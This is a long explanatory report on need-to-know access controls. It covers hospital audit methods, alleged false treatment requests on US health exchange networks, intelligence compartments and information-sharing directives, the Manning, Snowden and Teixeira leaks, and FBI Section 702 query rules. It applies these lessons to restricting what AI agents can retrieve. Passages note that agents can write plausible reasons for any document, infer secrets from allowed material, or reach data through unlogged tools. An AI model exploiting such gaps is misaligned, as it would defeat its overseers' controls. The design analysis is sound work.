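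So anomaly detection has the same problem as explanation-based auditing. Real misuse is probably rare compared with ordinary work, so a method that wrongly flags only a few per cent of ordinary accesses still produces many more false alarms than real cases. The new fields may help most when a hospital combines the two methods and reviews only accesses that are both unusual and unexplained. An emergency doctor's search at 3 a.m. would be unusual for a billing clerk, but an admission record explains it, so the hospital would not review it.

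### False treatment purposes on exchange networks

A hospital knows the names and departments of its own employees, but it knows much less about an outside organisation that requests records through an exchange network. For these requests, it relies on the purpose of use, which is the reason the requester declares. Because of HIPAA's treatment exemption, a requester who falsely declares treatment may obtain the whole record.

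Two national frameworks, Carequality and the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), carry many of these requests in the United States. Private organisations created Carequality, while Congress created TEFCA, which the federal government operates. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *Navigating recent developments in the health information technology sector*, neither framework vets or monitors access itself. Instead, the companies that connect members to the frameworks must ensure that these members, who are their own customers, make requests only for a proper medical purpose.

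On 13 January 2026 Epic, a large supplier of electronic record systems, sued one of these connecting companies, Health Gorilla, and several of its customers. Trinity Health, UMass Memorial Health, Reid Health and OCHIN joined Epic as plaintiffs. They allege that the defendants improperly obtained nearly 300,000 patient records. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues* describes an alleged scheme in which companies claimed to need records for treatment, then marketed them to lawyers looking for clients with particular diagnoses for mass lawsuits. The companies allegedly used fictitious websites, shell companies and sham provider numbers to look like real clinics.

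Epic also alleges that the companies inserted "junk data" into patients' records to make it appear that they were treating the patients. If so, they falsified the kind of evidence that explanation-based auditing depends on. Under Fabbri and LeFevre's templates, a document that a doctor produced about a patient explains why the doctor opened the record, so anyone who can write in the record can create that explanation. Healthcare Dive reports that, according to the complaint, records one company shared with Epic's customers showed no sign of treatment by a clinician but repeated earlier diagnoses that often feature in litigation. An auditor who only checked whether a document existed would have missed this.

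Health Gorilla denies the allegations. It asked the court to dismiss the case and argued that the plaintiffs had bypassed dispute procedures their contracts required. It called the lawsuit an attack on interoperability, the ability of different record systems to exchange data, and a threat to patient safety. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, said in a press statement carried by HealthLeaders that bypassing the frameworks could destabilise systems that hundreds of millions of patients depend on. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* summarises the company's position as a warning that the suit will discourage data sharing.

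One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, has settled. A judgment filed on 13 March 2026 permanently bars it from requesting, using or passing on records from Health Gorilla's Carequality platform, and requires it to delete those it had obtained (Bloomberg Law, *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access*, 2026). Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* reports that it paid no money.

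Accounts differ on how much GuardDog conceded. MedCity News (2026) reports that GuardDog admitted falsely presenting itself as a treatment provider to get records. A blog, Awesome Capital (2026), reports that the company neither admitted nor denied the complaint's allegations and that it had believed its activities were permissible. Both accounts may be right, since a company can agree to certain facts without accepting the whole complaint. The settlement does not establish what the other defendants did.

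Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving over 100,000 records for financial gain, but dropped those claims in June. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). If SelfRx is right, the problem of the shared login also exists between organisations, because a hospital's log can show a request in a company's name without showing who made it.

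Patients have also sued, and some blame the organisations that released the records. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026), dated 7 August, brings nine proposed class actions together before one federal judge in southern Florida. Health Gorilla is a defendant in all nine, and some also name Epic or hospitals, including Trinity Health. The judge will have to consider whether and when Health Gorilla knew of its customers' intentions, and whether Epic and the hospitals did enough to protect records from false requests. The panel said it intended to add Epic's own case to the group. The Sequoia Project's case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, lists that case as pending.

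### Warnings and bans

A warning can stop some people from opening a record, as it did at the Porto hospital. The log records the name of an employee who ignores a warning, and she could lose her job.

A company that loses its access to a network may be able to return as a different company. In October 2024, Carequality banned Integritort for a year after Epic reported that it was using records for purposes other than treatment. According to Epic's complaint, as reported by Healthcare Dive, a firm called Mammoth, co-founded by Integritort's former chief executive, began to obtain records through Health Gorilla that same month. If that is accurate, the ban interrupted the business for a few weeks at most, because it applied only to the company. The people behind it needed only a new company name and another connecting company that would accept their word that the records were for treatment.

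The federal regulator awarded a new contract in June 2026 to strengthen oversight of TEFCA's rules, as the number of records exchanged was growing rapidly (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*). A hospital's access log shows the contractor that a record went out for treatment, but the contractor must still find out from the requester whether a clinician ever saw the patient.

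## Clearances and compartments in intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies try to do more of their checking before anyone opens a file than hospitals do, which open records widely to staff and look for misuse afterwards. Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for access to classified information: an agency must have found the person eligible, normally through a background check that leads to a security clearance; the person must have signed a non-disclosure agreement; and the person must need to know the information. A computer can look up whether the first two conditions are met, but need-to-know depends on the person's current work.

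Officials can relax these conditions in special cases. Historians and former presidents may get access without a need to know if the agency that produced the information approves in writing. In an emergency, an agency head or a designated official may show classified information to people who aren't eligible for access, if an imminent threat to life or the defence of the country requires it. The agency has to disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly tell whoever produced the information. Someone other than the recipient has to approve the access, whereas a nurse who breaks the glass approves her own.

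### Who judges the need

Letting whoever holds the information decide who needs to see it works for paper files, because an officer who keeps a report in a safe can ask a visitor why she wants it. It doesn't suit a shared database, where no holder is present to question an analyst when she runs a search.

According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), relying on the holder of classified information is no longer enough now that so much of it is digital. Some security standards also make the reader responsible. For sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence that agencies guard most closely, people may acquire only what is essential to their assigned duties. In practice, readers then judge their own need, much as treating doctors do under many hospital policies.

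### Compartments, originator controls and access lists

Agencies make need-to-know enforceable partly by deciding in advance who needs certain information. A compartment is a subset of classified information that requires separate approval beyond a clearance. Suppose an agency puts everything it learns from one source into a compartment and approves 40 people to read it. A computer then only has to check whether a name is on the list. The agency has judged the need once for all 40 people and all the documents, even though one person may need only two of the documents.

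The order allows an especially strict kind of compartment, the special access programme. Only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the normal rules won't protect it. The number of people with access should be reasonably small, and the agency head reviews each programme every year.

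An agency that receives a classified document can usually pass it to another agency without asking the agency that produced it, as long as the new readers meet the three conditions. Originator control lets the producing agency prevent this by marking the document to show that others need its permission first. The marking is on the document itself, so it may be missing from an AI agent's notes.

Agencies also send some reports automatically to lists of recipients, which they must update at least once a year. Recipients are supposed to report any relevant change in their status. An analyst who changes jobs without telling anyone could keep receiving reports for her old job for months.

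Newer systems check attributes, which are recorded facts about the user and the document. In *Attribute-Based Authorization and Access Management* (2010), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told the US intelligence agencies it oversees to manage access this way. A report might carry labels for its classification, its compartment and the nationalities allowed to read it. The system compares these with the clearance, compartments and nationality recorded for the user. ODNI's technical specification *Intelligence Community Access Control* sets out how to combine such attributes into a yes-or-no decision.

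When such a system grants access to a report, it confirms that the user belongs to the right class of people. It can confirm that she needs the report today only if the attributes it checks include her current task and someone keeps that attribute up to date. A stricter system can test each search, as the FBI's rule for searching intercepted communications does.

The 2010 guidance covers access by "personnel or processes", so it extends to software. An agency could therefore give an AI agent its own attributes instead of all of its user's. If the analyst studying North Korean missiles has access to five compartments, an agent that reads shipping reports for her could have access to only one, and only until the task ends.

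### The 9/11 Commission's criticism

Investigators of the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that agencies had held many clues in separate files. *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes several ways information failed to reach people who could have used it. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify the future hijacker Nawaf al Hazmi in January 2000, but it had not distributed the information, and nobody asked for it. In other cases, an agency distributed information only within a compartment, or someone asked for information that the holder could not share.

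The commission's main objection was that need-to-know assumes an agency can tell in advance who will use a piece of information. In counterterrorism this is often impossible, because a visa application may seem unimportant until someone compares it with a flight manifest. The hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it tries to predict whether its back-scan agent will need the patient's HIV test.

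The commission also criticised the incentives. Officials risked criminal charges or discipline for sharing too much, but nothing for sharing too little. Nobody bore the consequences of overclassification, which means giving information a higher classification than it needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information*, a 2011 report for Congress, adds that overclassification creates administrative work and undermines respect for the whole system.

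The commission proposed that reports should separate what the agency had learned from how it had learned it, so that many people could read the findings. Anyone who needed more could query the network, which would allow or refuse each query under its rules and record it for auditors. The commission thought experts would not know what to ask unless they could first find the clues that prompted the question.

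Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004 and gave the director the job of making intelligence as widely available as security allowed. Government Executive's *New intelligence sharing strategy shifts from ‘need to share’* (2008) reports that the director at the time, Mike McConnell, wanted agencies to accept a "responsibility to provide" information. He made this a formal rule in January 2009 with Intelligence Community Directive 501.

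### Finding a report without reading it

Directive 501 separates discovering that a report exists from reading it. Officials called stewards must make their agency's information discoverable by automated search. Authorised staff must look for information that may help their work and request what they find. Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009) notes that senior officials can exempt information from discovery if disclosure to other agencies could compromise sources, methods or activities.

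ODNI's later directive on data management, *ICD 504* (June 2024), expands what such searches can cover by requiring agencies to describe all their data in a shared catalogue. Agencies may list exempt items in a separate inventory.

ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) sets out what happens when someone finds a report but cannot open it. The requester writes to the report's steward, explaining her role and what her assigned work requires. The steward must accept that this explanation meets the need-to-know condition unless there is specific information to the contrary.

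A steward who refuses a request must give written reasons. The two permitted reasons are that specific facts show the risk of sharing significantly outweighs the requester's need, and that sharing would break a legal restriction, such as a court order. Each agency has a sensitive review board made up of a few senior officials, and the requester's board can challenge the refusal.

| Step | Time allowed, in business days |
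|---|---|
| The requester writes to the steward and copies in both agencies' boards | No limit |
| If the steward refuses, the boards receive the written reasons | 10 |
| The requester's board consults her and decides whether to dispute the refusal | 5 |
| The two boards review the refusal together | 7 |
| The boards send an unresolved dispute to the director's office | 3 |
| A senior review group checks the file and forwards it to the director | 15 |
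| The director decides in writing | No limit |

If everyone uses the full time allowed, a dispute takes 40 business days, or eight weeks, to reach the director. Legal restrictions can add another ten business days. Requesters can ask for a faster review when lives are at risk or an urgent decision depends on the information.

ODNI encourages the boards to consider releasing part of a report, or a version with sensitive details removed, as alternatives to releasing all of it or none. Board members normally have clearance for everything, including information exempt from discovery, and can request items on behalf of colleagues who don't know the items exist. This partly addresses the commission's concern that people cannot request information they cannot find.

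### How an AI agent could use the procedure

Suppose the missile analyst asks an agent to find out who supplied a valve found in the wreckage of a North Korean rocket. The agent searches the catalogue and finds that another agency holds a report on a shipping company. The agent can see the report's title, date and steward, but not its text. It sends a request that states the analyst's assignment and why the company may matter. The steward could release one paragraph that names the supplier and withhold the rest, which might identify an informant. The agent's context would then contain that paragraph and the catalogue entry.

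The same design would work for the hospital's back-scan agent. It could start with a list of document types and dates instead of the patient's record, then request each document it needs and give a reason. The hospital would have a record of what the agent asked for and why, which an ordinary access log lacks.

The procedure would need changes before software could use it. ODNI wrote it for cleared officials, who can lose their jobs for a false statement, so it was reasonable to let stewards accept a requester's account of her own need. A language model can write a plausible reason for any document in the catalogue, so the steward would need to check the reason against something the agent did not write, such as the analyst's recorded assignment.

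The number of requests could also be a problem. An official might send a few a month, and a senior board can discuss the refusals. An agent that searches all day could send hundreds, so software would have to answer most of them under fixed rules and pass the unusual ones to people. Eight weeks is also far too long for a task the analyst wants finished by the afternoon.

A catalogue entry can reveal a secret on its own, as the referral lists in Norwegian hospitals did. An entry that reads "HIV test, March" shows that the patient was tested, even if the agent never sees the result. Directive 501 deals with this by exempting some items from discovery, and a hospital could do the same for sensitive document types. The agent then could not discover the HIV test in the few cases where it matters, so someone who could see the full record, as a review board member can, would have to point it out.

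### Missed connections after the reforms

On Christmas Day 2009, eleven months after McConnell signed the directive, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate a bomb on a flight to Detroit. His father had warned US embassy officers in Nigeria that he might have become radicalised. A Senate inquiry, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found no intention to limit access to the relevant reports. But some reports did not reach every office that needed them, and some FBI counterterrorism analysts could not open all the relevant reports.

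Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had created to combine terrorism intelligence, also failed to connect the reports. Two senators blamed the technology. Analysts had to search several databases separately, in the time left over from their daily work, and link the results from memory. Permission to see more would have helped these analysts little without better search.

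A shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, had killed 13 people the month before. Another Senate inquiry found that the FBI and the Department of Defense had failed to link what each knew about the accused, Major Nidal Hasan. The FBI relied on staff on loan to its terrorism task forces to lead investigations, but they often lacked adequate access to its databases. Hasan had also sent messages to a terrorism suspect, and the FBI could not easily match the early ones with the later ones.

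Officials credited sharing with helping to stop a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009 and with contributing to the operation against Osama bin Laden in 2011. Given these successes, the failures of 2009 show that access was only part of the problem, not that the reforms were useless.

### Manning, Snowden and the monitoring of users

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, downloaded a huge number of State Department cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2010. The cables were on SIPRNet, a network for classified information that had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the Department of Defense alone. After the leak, the State Department stopped making cables available on SIPRNet. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, concluded that "need-to-share got us into trouble".

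Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its documents in 2013. Administrators need broad permissions to keep computers running. If those permissions also let them open the files on the computers, they can read far more than almost any analyst.

The Manning leak prompted agencies to watch their users more closely. In March 2011 Corin Stone, the official in charge of information sharing among the agencies, told Congress that they planned to limit what each person could find and open, monitor activity for anomalies, and make it harder to copy data in bulk, for instance by disabling thumb drives. A bill that Congress passed that year required an automated system for detecting insider threats by October 2013. According to media accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, government systems already had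 features to block large downloads or record who made them, but nobody had switched them on.

Controls on copying work best against someone who takes thousands of files at once and much less well against someone who reads a page and remembers it. The Congressional Research Service points out that some of the most damaging secrets, such as an agent's identity or the fact that a code has been broken, fit in a short document.

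### The Teixeira case

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts. The job required a login to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the Pentagon's top secret network, and the login also let him read the intelligence stored there. The FBI believes he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. He first posted paragraphs he had rewritten, and from about January 2023, photographs of documents. Agents arrested him on 13 April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence.

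The Air Force Inspector General describes four occasions when people in Jack Teixeira's unit noticed him seeking out intelligence. In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing it on top secret websites. His supervisor heard about this, but nobody wrote it down.

On 15 September a colleague saw him reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. The unit told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he had destroyed it. His supervisor and a colleague wrote a memo, and the unit ordered him to stop researching anything he had no need to know.

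At an intelligence briefing on 25 October, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what appeared to be top secret information. When challenged, he said the information was also publicly available, which was apparently untrue. The unit ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote a second memo.

On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw Jack Teixeira viewing intelligence again. More senior members of the squadron then learned of three of the four incidents. After discussing the matter, the squadron gave security officials a much milder version of events and did not pass on the memos. The officials took no further action.

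Three people in the unit understood their duty to report what they knew and deliberately did not. Some members feared that security officials would "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. The investigation found no evidence that the leaker's supervisors knew about the disclosures.

Many in the unit also misunderstood the rule, believing that a top secret clearance and a JWICS login entitled them to read whatever they could find on the network. The unit had added to the confusion by encouraging computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to see why their work mattered. The inspector general considered this improper because the briefings contained more highly classified information than the staff needed for that purpose.

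On night shifts when no intelligence mission was running, a crew of three was alone in the building, mainly to watch the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones. Nobody monitored the printers, so a crew member could print a large number of top secret documents without detection.

The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* reports disciplinary or administrative action against 15 people for dereliction of duty. They ranged in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Defense One's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). The Air Force relieved the wing's commander of his command, moved the intelligence group's mission to other units, and promised better enforcement of need-to-know for electronic and printed information.

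The unit twice ordered Teixeira to stop, but his login still gave him access to the same pages. A developer who only instructs an AI agent not to read psychiatric notes is relying on the same kind of order. If the developer removes the tool that opens the notes, the agent can't read them regardless of its instructions. The inspector general's distinction between maintaining a system and reading its contents also applies to agents. An agent that repairs a hospital's database may need to restart it, check its storage and move files, but it rarely needs a patient's diagnosis in its context.

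Teixeira's method shows a gap in the monitoring planned after Manning. For almost a year he mostly posted text he had rewritten, so a control on bulk copying would have detected little. In the four incidents, people noticed him by watching his screen or listening to his questions. Few people watch an agent's screen, so an organisation that runs agents would depend much more on software to detect the equivalent behaviour.

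### Missed connections against mass disclosure

Leaks are easier to count than failures to connect related intelligence. An investigator can trace a leaked document to a login, but a report that nobody requested leaves no such evidence, and the agency may learn only after an attack that someone needed it. Officials comparing the two risks therefore tend to have better evidence for restricting access than for widening it.

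Some restrictions can limit leaks with little effect on analysts' work. Teixeira's job was to keep computers working, so barring him from intelligence reports would not have hidden a terrorist plot from any analyst. The same is probably true of most administrators. Manning is a harder case, because she was an analyst and the reforms after 2001 aimed to let analysts see more. Still, a limit on the number of cables she could download would have prevented most of the damage while letting her read any cable she needed.

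Limiting the number of documents would be useful for agents too, though an agent can do harm with very few. An agent may also infer something secret by combining documents it is allowed to read, and neither a compartment list nor a download limit would necessarily prevent that.

### AI agents in the intelligence agencies

*Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026) reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, an AI platform built by the CIA. It summarises open-source intelligence, which comes from publicly available material. In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology and would "take smart risks". *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of publicly disclosed directives, includes one on artificial intelligence dated 17 January 2025.

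These sources contain little about how agencies limit what their own AI agents read. Osiris is a weak test of need-to-know, because the material it summarises is public. A much better test would be an agent that searches classified reports for an analyst who has access to several compartments. Under the 2010 guidance, an agency could give that agent access to fewer compartments than the analyst has. The guidance does not specify who should decide which compartments a task needs, or how soon after the task the agent should lose access to them.

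## The FBI's rule for searching intercepted communications

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) requires staff who already have access to one store of intercepted communications to be able to justify each search of it. This rule is narrower than a compartment list, which specifies in advance who may read a body of intelligence.

The intercepted communications are collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). This 2008 provision requires US phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad whom intelligence agencies select as targets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the agencies' procedures once a year, and the agencies don't need a court order for each target. They may not target "US persons", broadly citizens, permanent residents and US organisations. But when a target in Vienna exchanges messages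 with a cousin in Ohio, the agencies hold the cousin's messages too.

An FBI analyst can search the store for the cousin's name and read what he wrote, although no judge approved surveillance of him. The fullest public account of these searches is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Office of the Inspector General at the Department of Justice (DOJ), the FBI's parent department. It concentrates on the year from 20 April 2024, during which between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the store. The FBI receives only material relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2024, this material covered about 3.67% of all targets.

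### Three conditions for each search

With a few exceptions, every search must meet a "query standard" that the court has approved. The person searching must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence and have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some. The search must also be reasonably tailored to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

Suppose an analyst investigating a foreign hacking group learns that one member has exchanged emails with an engineer at a Texas power company. A search for the engineer's email address, limited to the file on that group, would probably meet the standard. A search for all the company's employees probably would not, because the analyst has no facts about most of them. A search to find out about the engineer's divorce would have the wrong purpose. Even searching for a misspelt name breaks the rule, because the analyst has no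 facts about anyone it might identify.

The FBI's query rule is the closest human precedent for context scoping because it limits what an analyst who already has access can retrieve in each search. Hospital roles and compartments can stay the same for months, whereas whether a search meets the query standard depends on what the analyst knows that day. For searches about US persons, the FBI must also record the search term, the date, who ran the search and the facts that person relied on. A reviewer can then compare the search with the reason for it, which an ordinary access log does not allow.

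The standard could settle some of the doubtful cases in the hospital. If the back-scan agent had read that a patient had been in pain for three weeks and had a fever, those specific facts would support searching for an HIV result. The agent would have no such facts for a patient who had finished six weeks of physiotherapy without relief, so the search would not meet the standard.

However, the standard is looser than the necessity test that Zhang and colleagues apply to agents, because a search may be likely to find intelligence that the investigation does not need. The standard also applies only to the search and does not limit how many of the results the analyst reads.

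### The controls, from 2019 to 2024

For several years, reviewers found few serious problems. From about 2016, lawyers in DOJ's National Security Division found a growing number of searches that broke the standard, often because staff misunderstood it. A "batch job" tool made this worse by letting users run many search terms under one justification. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures, as staff carried them out, were inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

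The FBI first responded in 2019 by requiring a written reason for searches about US persons, as the CIA and the NSA already did. The system hid the results until the user gave a reason. At first users could choose one from a menu, much like Norwegian hospital staff using an override. The court doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts, so in autumn 2021 the FBI made users write their own reasons. Some still found ways to open the results without giving a reason, and in September 2023 the FBI began requiring one before the search ran.

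The inspector general thinks written reasons probably helped, because they made staff think about the standard and gave auditors something to check. Among the searches that DOJ lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after April 2024. Several other controls began in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the written reasons.

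The early reforms did not stop the violations. In 2020 and 2021, reviewers found improper searches for people arrested around the summer 2020 protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its two main search systems so that users had to opt in to search Section 702 material. Previously, searches had included this material unless the user opted out, a default meant to reduce the chance of missing a threat. Many employees had searched intercepted messages without intending to or even knowing it. The inspector general credits the change with a "major impact" on improper searches. The court found no other apparent explanation for the steep drop in searches about US persons over the next three months.

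In June 2021, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the requirement to all batch jobs. Reviewers had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs from 2019 to 2021. After the 2023 extension, they found two batch jobs that failed the standard. Staff also ran fewer batch jobs, with five between March and May 2025 compared with 51 in the same months of 2022.

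In March 2022 the FBI began requiring prior approval for sensitive searches. The deputy director, the FBI's second-in-command, must now approve searches about politicians, candidates, political organisations or journalists, and a lawyer must approve those about religious organisations. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he considered whether each search was necessary and whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. That is closer to a test of necessity than the query standard is. He refused several requests, but the FBI kept no record of refusals, so nobody can study how he decided which to refuse. Some requests waited weeks or months. In the year under review, DOJ lawyers found no sensitive search that failed the query standard, although nine lacked the required approval.

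The FBI added penalties for negligent searches in June 2023. An employee who searches negligently loses access until retrained. After a second incident within two years, a lawyer must approve all the employee's searches for two weeks to a year, and a third leads to a full review of whether the employee should keep access. By November 2024 the FBI had judged more than 800 matters and found negligence in six. One of the six employees had labelled a search about a US person as foreign to avoid writing a reason. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The inspector general believes the penalties probably improved compliance but could not measure by how much.

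In April 2024, Congress wrote many of these controls into law through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The act requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about a US person in advance, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The FBI has so far let only lawyers approve these searches. RISAA also banned most searches intended solely to find evidence of a crime. It requires DOJ to audit every search that the FBI identifies as concerning a US person, within 180 days of the search. According to the inspector general, the approval rule probably contributed to the high compliance that followed, and the ban nearly eliminated improper searches for criminal evidence. The inspector general also calls oversight "instrumental" in finding the FBI's earlier problems.

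### The number of searches

The FBI has reported far fewer searches about US persons each year since 2021, apart from a rise in 2025, and has also changed how it counts them. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a critical analysis, explains that the FBI once counted every search but now counts a repeated search term only once, which approximates the number of people searched for.

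| Year to November | Reported searches about US persons | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | All searches of systems that included Section 702 material |
| 2021, later count | 2,964,643 | Repeated terms counted once |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | All searches, after the change to opting in |
| 2022, later count | 119,383 | Repeated terms counted once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Repeated terms counted once |
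| 2024 | 5,518 | The same, but without searches made through a filter |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The same, with some filter searches missing |

The 3.4 million and 5,518 figures were counted differently, but the change of method explains little of the decline, because under the newer method alone the count fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2024. The 2021 figure was also unusually high. Batch jobs in one investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to compromise US infrastructure caused most of the increase from 852,894 in 2020. Much of the later drop came when the FBI stopped including Section 702 material in searches by default, so it partly reflects the end of unintended searches.

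The 2025 figure is 34% higher than the 2024 figure. ODNI said the number had "slightly increased", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

### How many searches broke the rule

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing first sampled 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021 and found that 82% met the query standard. In a second sample of 558 searches, from July 2021 to March 2022, 96% met it. Both samples included searches of material collected under individual FISA court orders as well as under Section 702.

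DOJ's National Security Division then reviewed about 9,089 searches labelled as concerning US persons in the year after RISAA. It found that 98.6% followed all the procedures and 99.3% met the query standard. The 99.3% figure is the better one to compare with the audits, which tested the same standard. The reviewers and samples differed, so it is clearer that compliance improved than by exactly how much.

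Of the 68 searches that failed the standard, 37 contained typing errors and 13 mostly involved staff who left out a lawyer-approved limit, such as a type of case. Only the remaining 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. The inspector general relied on the division's legal judgements and did not recheck individual searches.

The review of every search about a US person depends on staff labelling those searches correctly. In 2021, reviewers found more than 60,000 searches with labelling errors. In over 90% of that year's errors, staff had failed to mark a US person. Labelling has improved greatly since then. DOJ lawyers later examined 10,667 searches labelled as foreign, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, and found 64 that concerned US persons. For most of those 64, staff had not obtained the lawyer's approval they would have needed had they labelled the search correctly.

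### A filter that nobody counted as a search

The FBI's main search system also gave staff a way to find Americans' messages that didn't count as a search. A user could open a foreign target's communications, choose someone from a list of "participants", the people in contact with that target, and see that person's messages. The analyst in the earlier example would have needed a lawyer's approval and a written reason to type the Texas engineer's address into the search box, but she could have picked him from the list without either, and the system would not have recorded her choice.

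DOJ lawyers have no direct access to the system and learn about it partly by watching FBI staff use it. They learned of the filter in August 2024 and told the court. After several months of study, they concluded that each use was a search under the law. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and rebuilt it to record each use and show users the usual questions. It switched the filter back on later that year, after DOJ approved the new version.

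DOJ had no record of past uses of the filter, so it could not check whether they had met the query standard. It reasoned that most of them probably had, provided the original search was proper, because the filter only narrowed the results. That is plausible for an analyst who wanted fewer messages to read. But a proper search for a foreign target does not justify reading everything one particular American wrote to him. DOJ did accept that the uses involving US persons had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping.

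AI agents can have the same gap. A hospital might use a pre-execution gate to check every search its agent makes, but overlook a tool that sorts a patient's documents or lists recent results. If that tool puts the HIV result into the agent's context, the agent has retrieved it, even though the hospital's log shows no search.

### The court's ruling of March 2026

In March 2026 the court objected to further filters. Its opinion is still secret, so the public knows of it only through press reports and statements by people who want it released. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The court nevertheless approved another year of surveillance.

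The Brennan Center is an advocacy group that wants warrants for these searches. Its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing reports in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, says that after the first filter closed, the FBI used a similar one, apparently with DOJ's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If so, the problem was not limited to one badly designed menu. DOJ appealed the court's limits on the tools, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cites the *New York Times*.

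The government had released the court's previous annual opinion, dated 18 March 2025, on 12 September that year (ODNI, 2025). That was 178 days later, within the 180 days that the administration's documents allow for a review. For the 2026 opinion, the 180 days ended on 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion and demanded an explanation by 6 November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued ODNI on 24 November to obtain it. The opinion was still unpublished on 4 December.

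### Two readings of the figures

The government's reviewers see the fall in searches and the rise in compliance as evidence that the controls work. The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be carrying out the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier, but cautioned that one year was too short to show a lasting change. In April 2024, before it knew of the filter, the surveillance court wrote that the drop in searches by itself indicated that FBI practices had become less intrusive.

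Just Security argues that the true search totals and compliance rates for 2024 and 2025 are unknown because nobody counted or audited the filter searches. It adds that the number of searches matters less than the lack of a judge's approval. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching for an American's messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from collecting them. A lower court then found the searches in that case unconstitutional.

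The critics also cite the low figures to rebut the government's earlier argument that a warrant requirement would overwhelm the courts. That argument is harder to defend for several thousand searches a year than for 200,000. Most of the proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, and seek a warrant only if so. By the government's own statistics, this would cut the number of applications by between 62% and 98%.

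The missing records affect the small recent figures much more than the long decline. Staff would have had to use the filter millions of times to cancel out the fall since 2021, but a few thousand uses would have doubled the total for 2024. Once RISAA made ordinary searches slower, staff had a motive to use the filter instead, although there is no log to show whether they did. The 98.6% compliance rate is good evidence about the searches that staff labelled and the system recorded, but it doesn't cover the filter, which lacked the controls.

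### Audit fatigue

An employee who wants to search intercepted communications for a US person must fill in a long form, write a reason and wait for a lawyer. The National Security Division and the FBI's auditors then review the search, and either may send questions weeks later. Staff told the inspector general of "audit fatigue", and some used the term "FISA jail" for what happens to people who break the rule. Many searches find nothing, so some employees apparently decide that searching is not worth the effort.

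Several FBI and DOJ witnesses were very concerned that staff were not running searches they should, and that the FBI could miss a serious threat as a result. DOJ lawyers now use their visits to field offices to encourage proper searches. Witnesses also feared that a new training tool, which rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk, might discourage staff further. Almost all the witnesses wanted a practice system where staff could learn to write searches without risking a violation.

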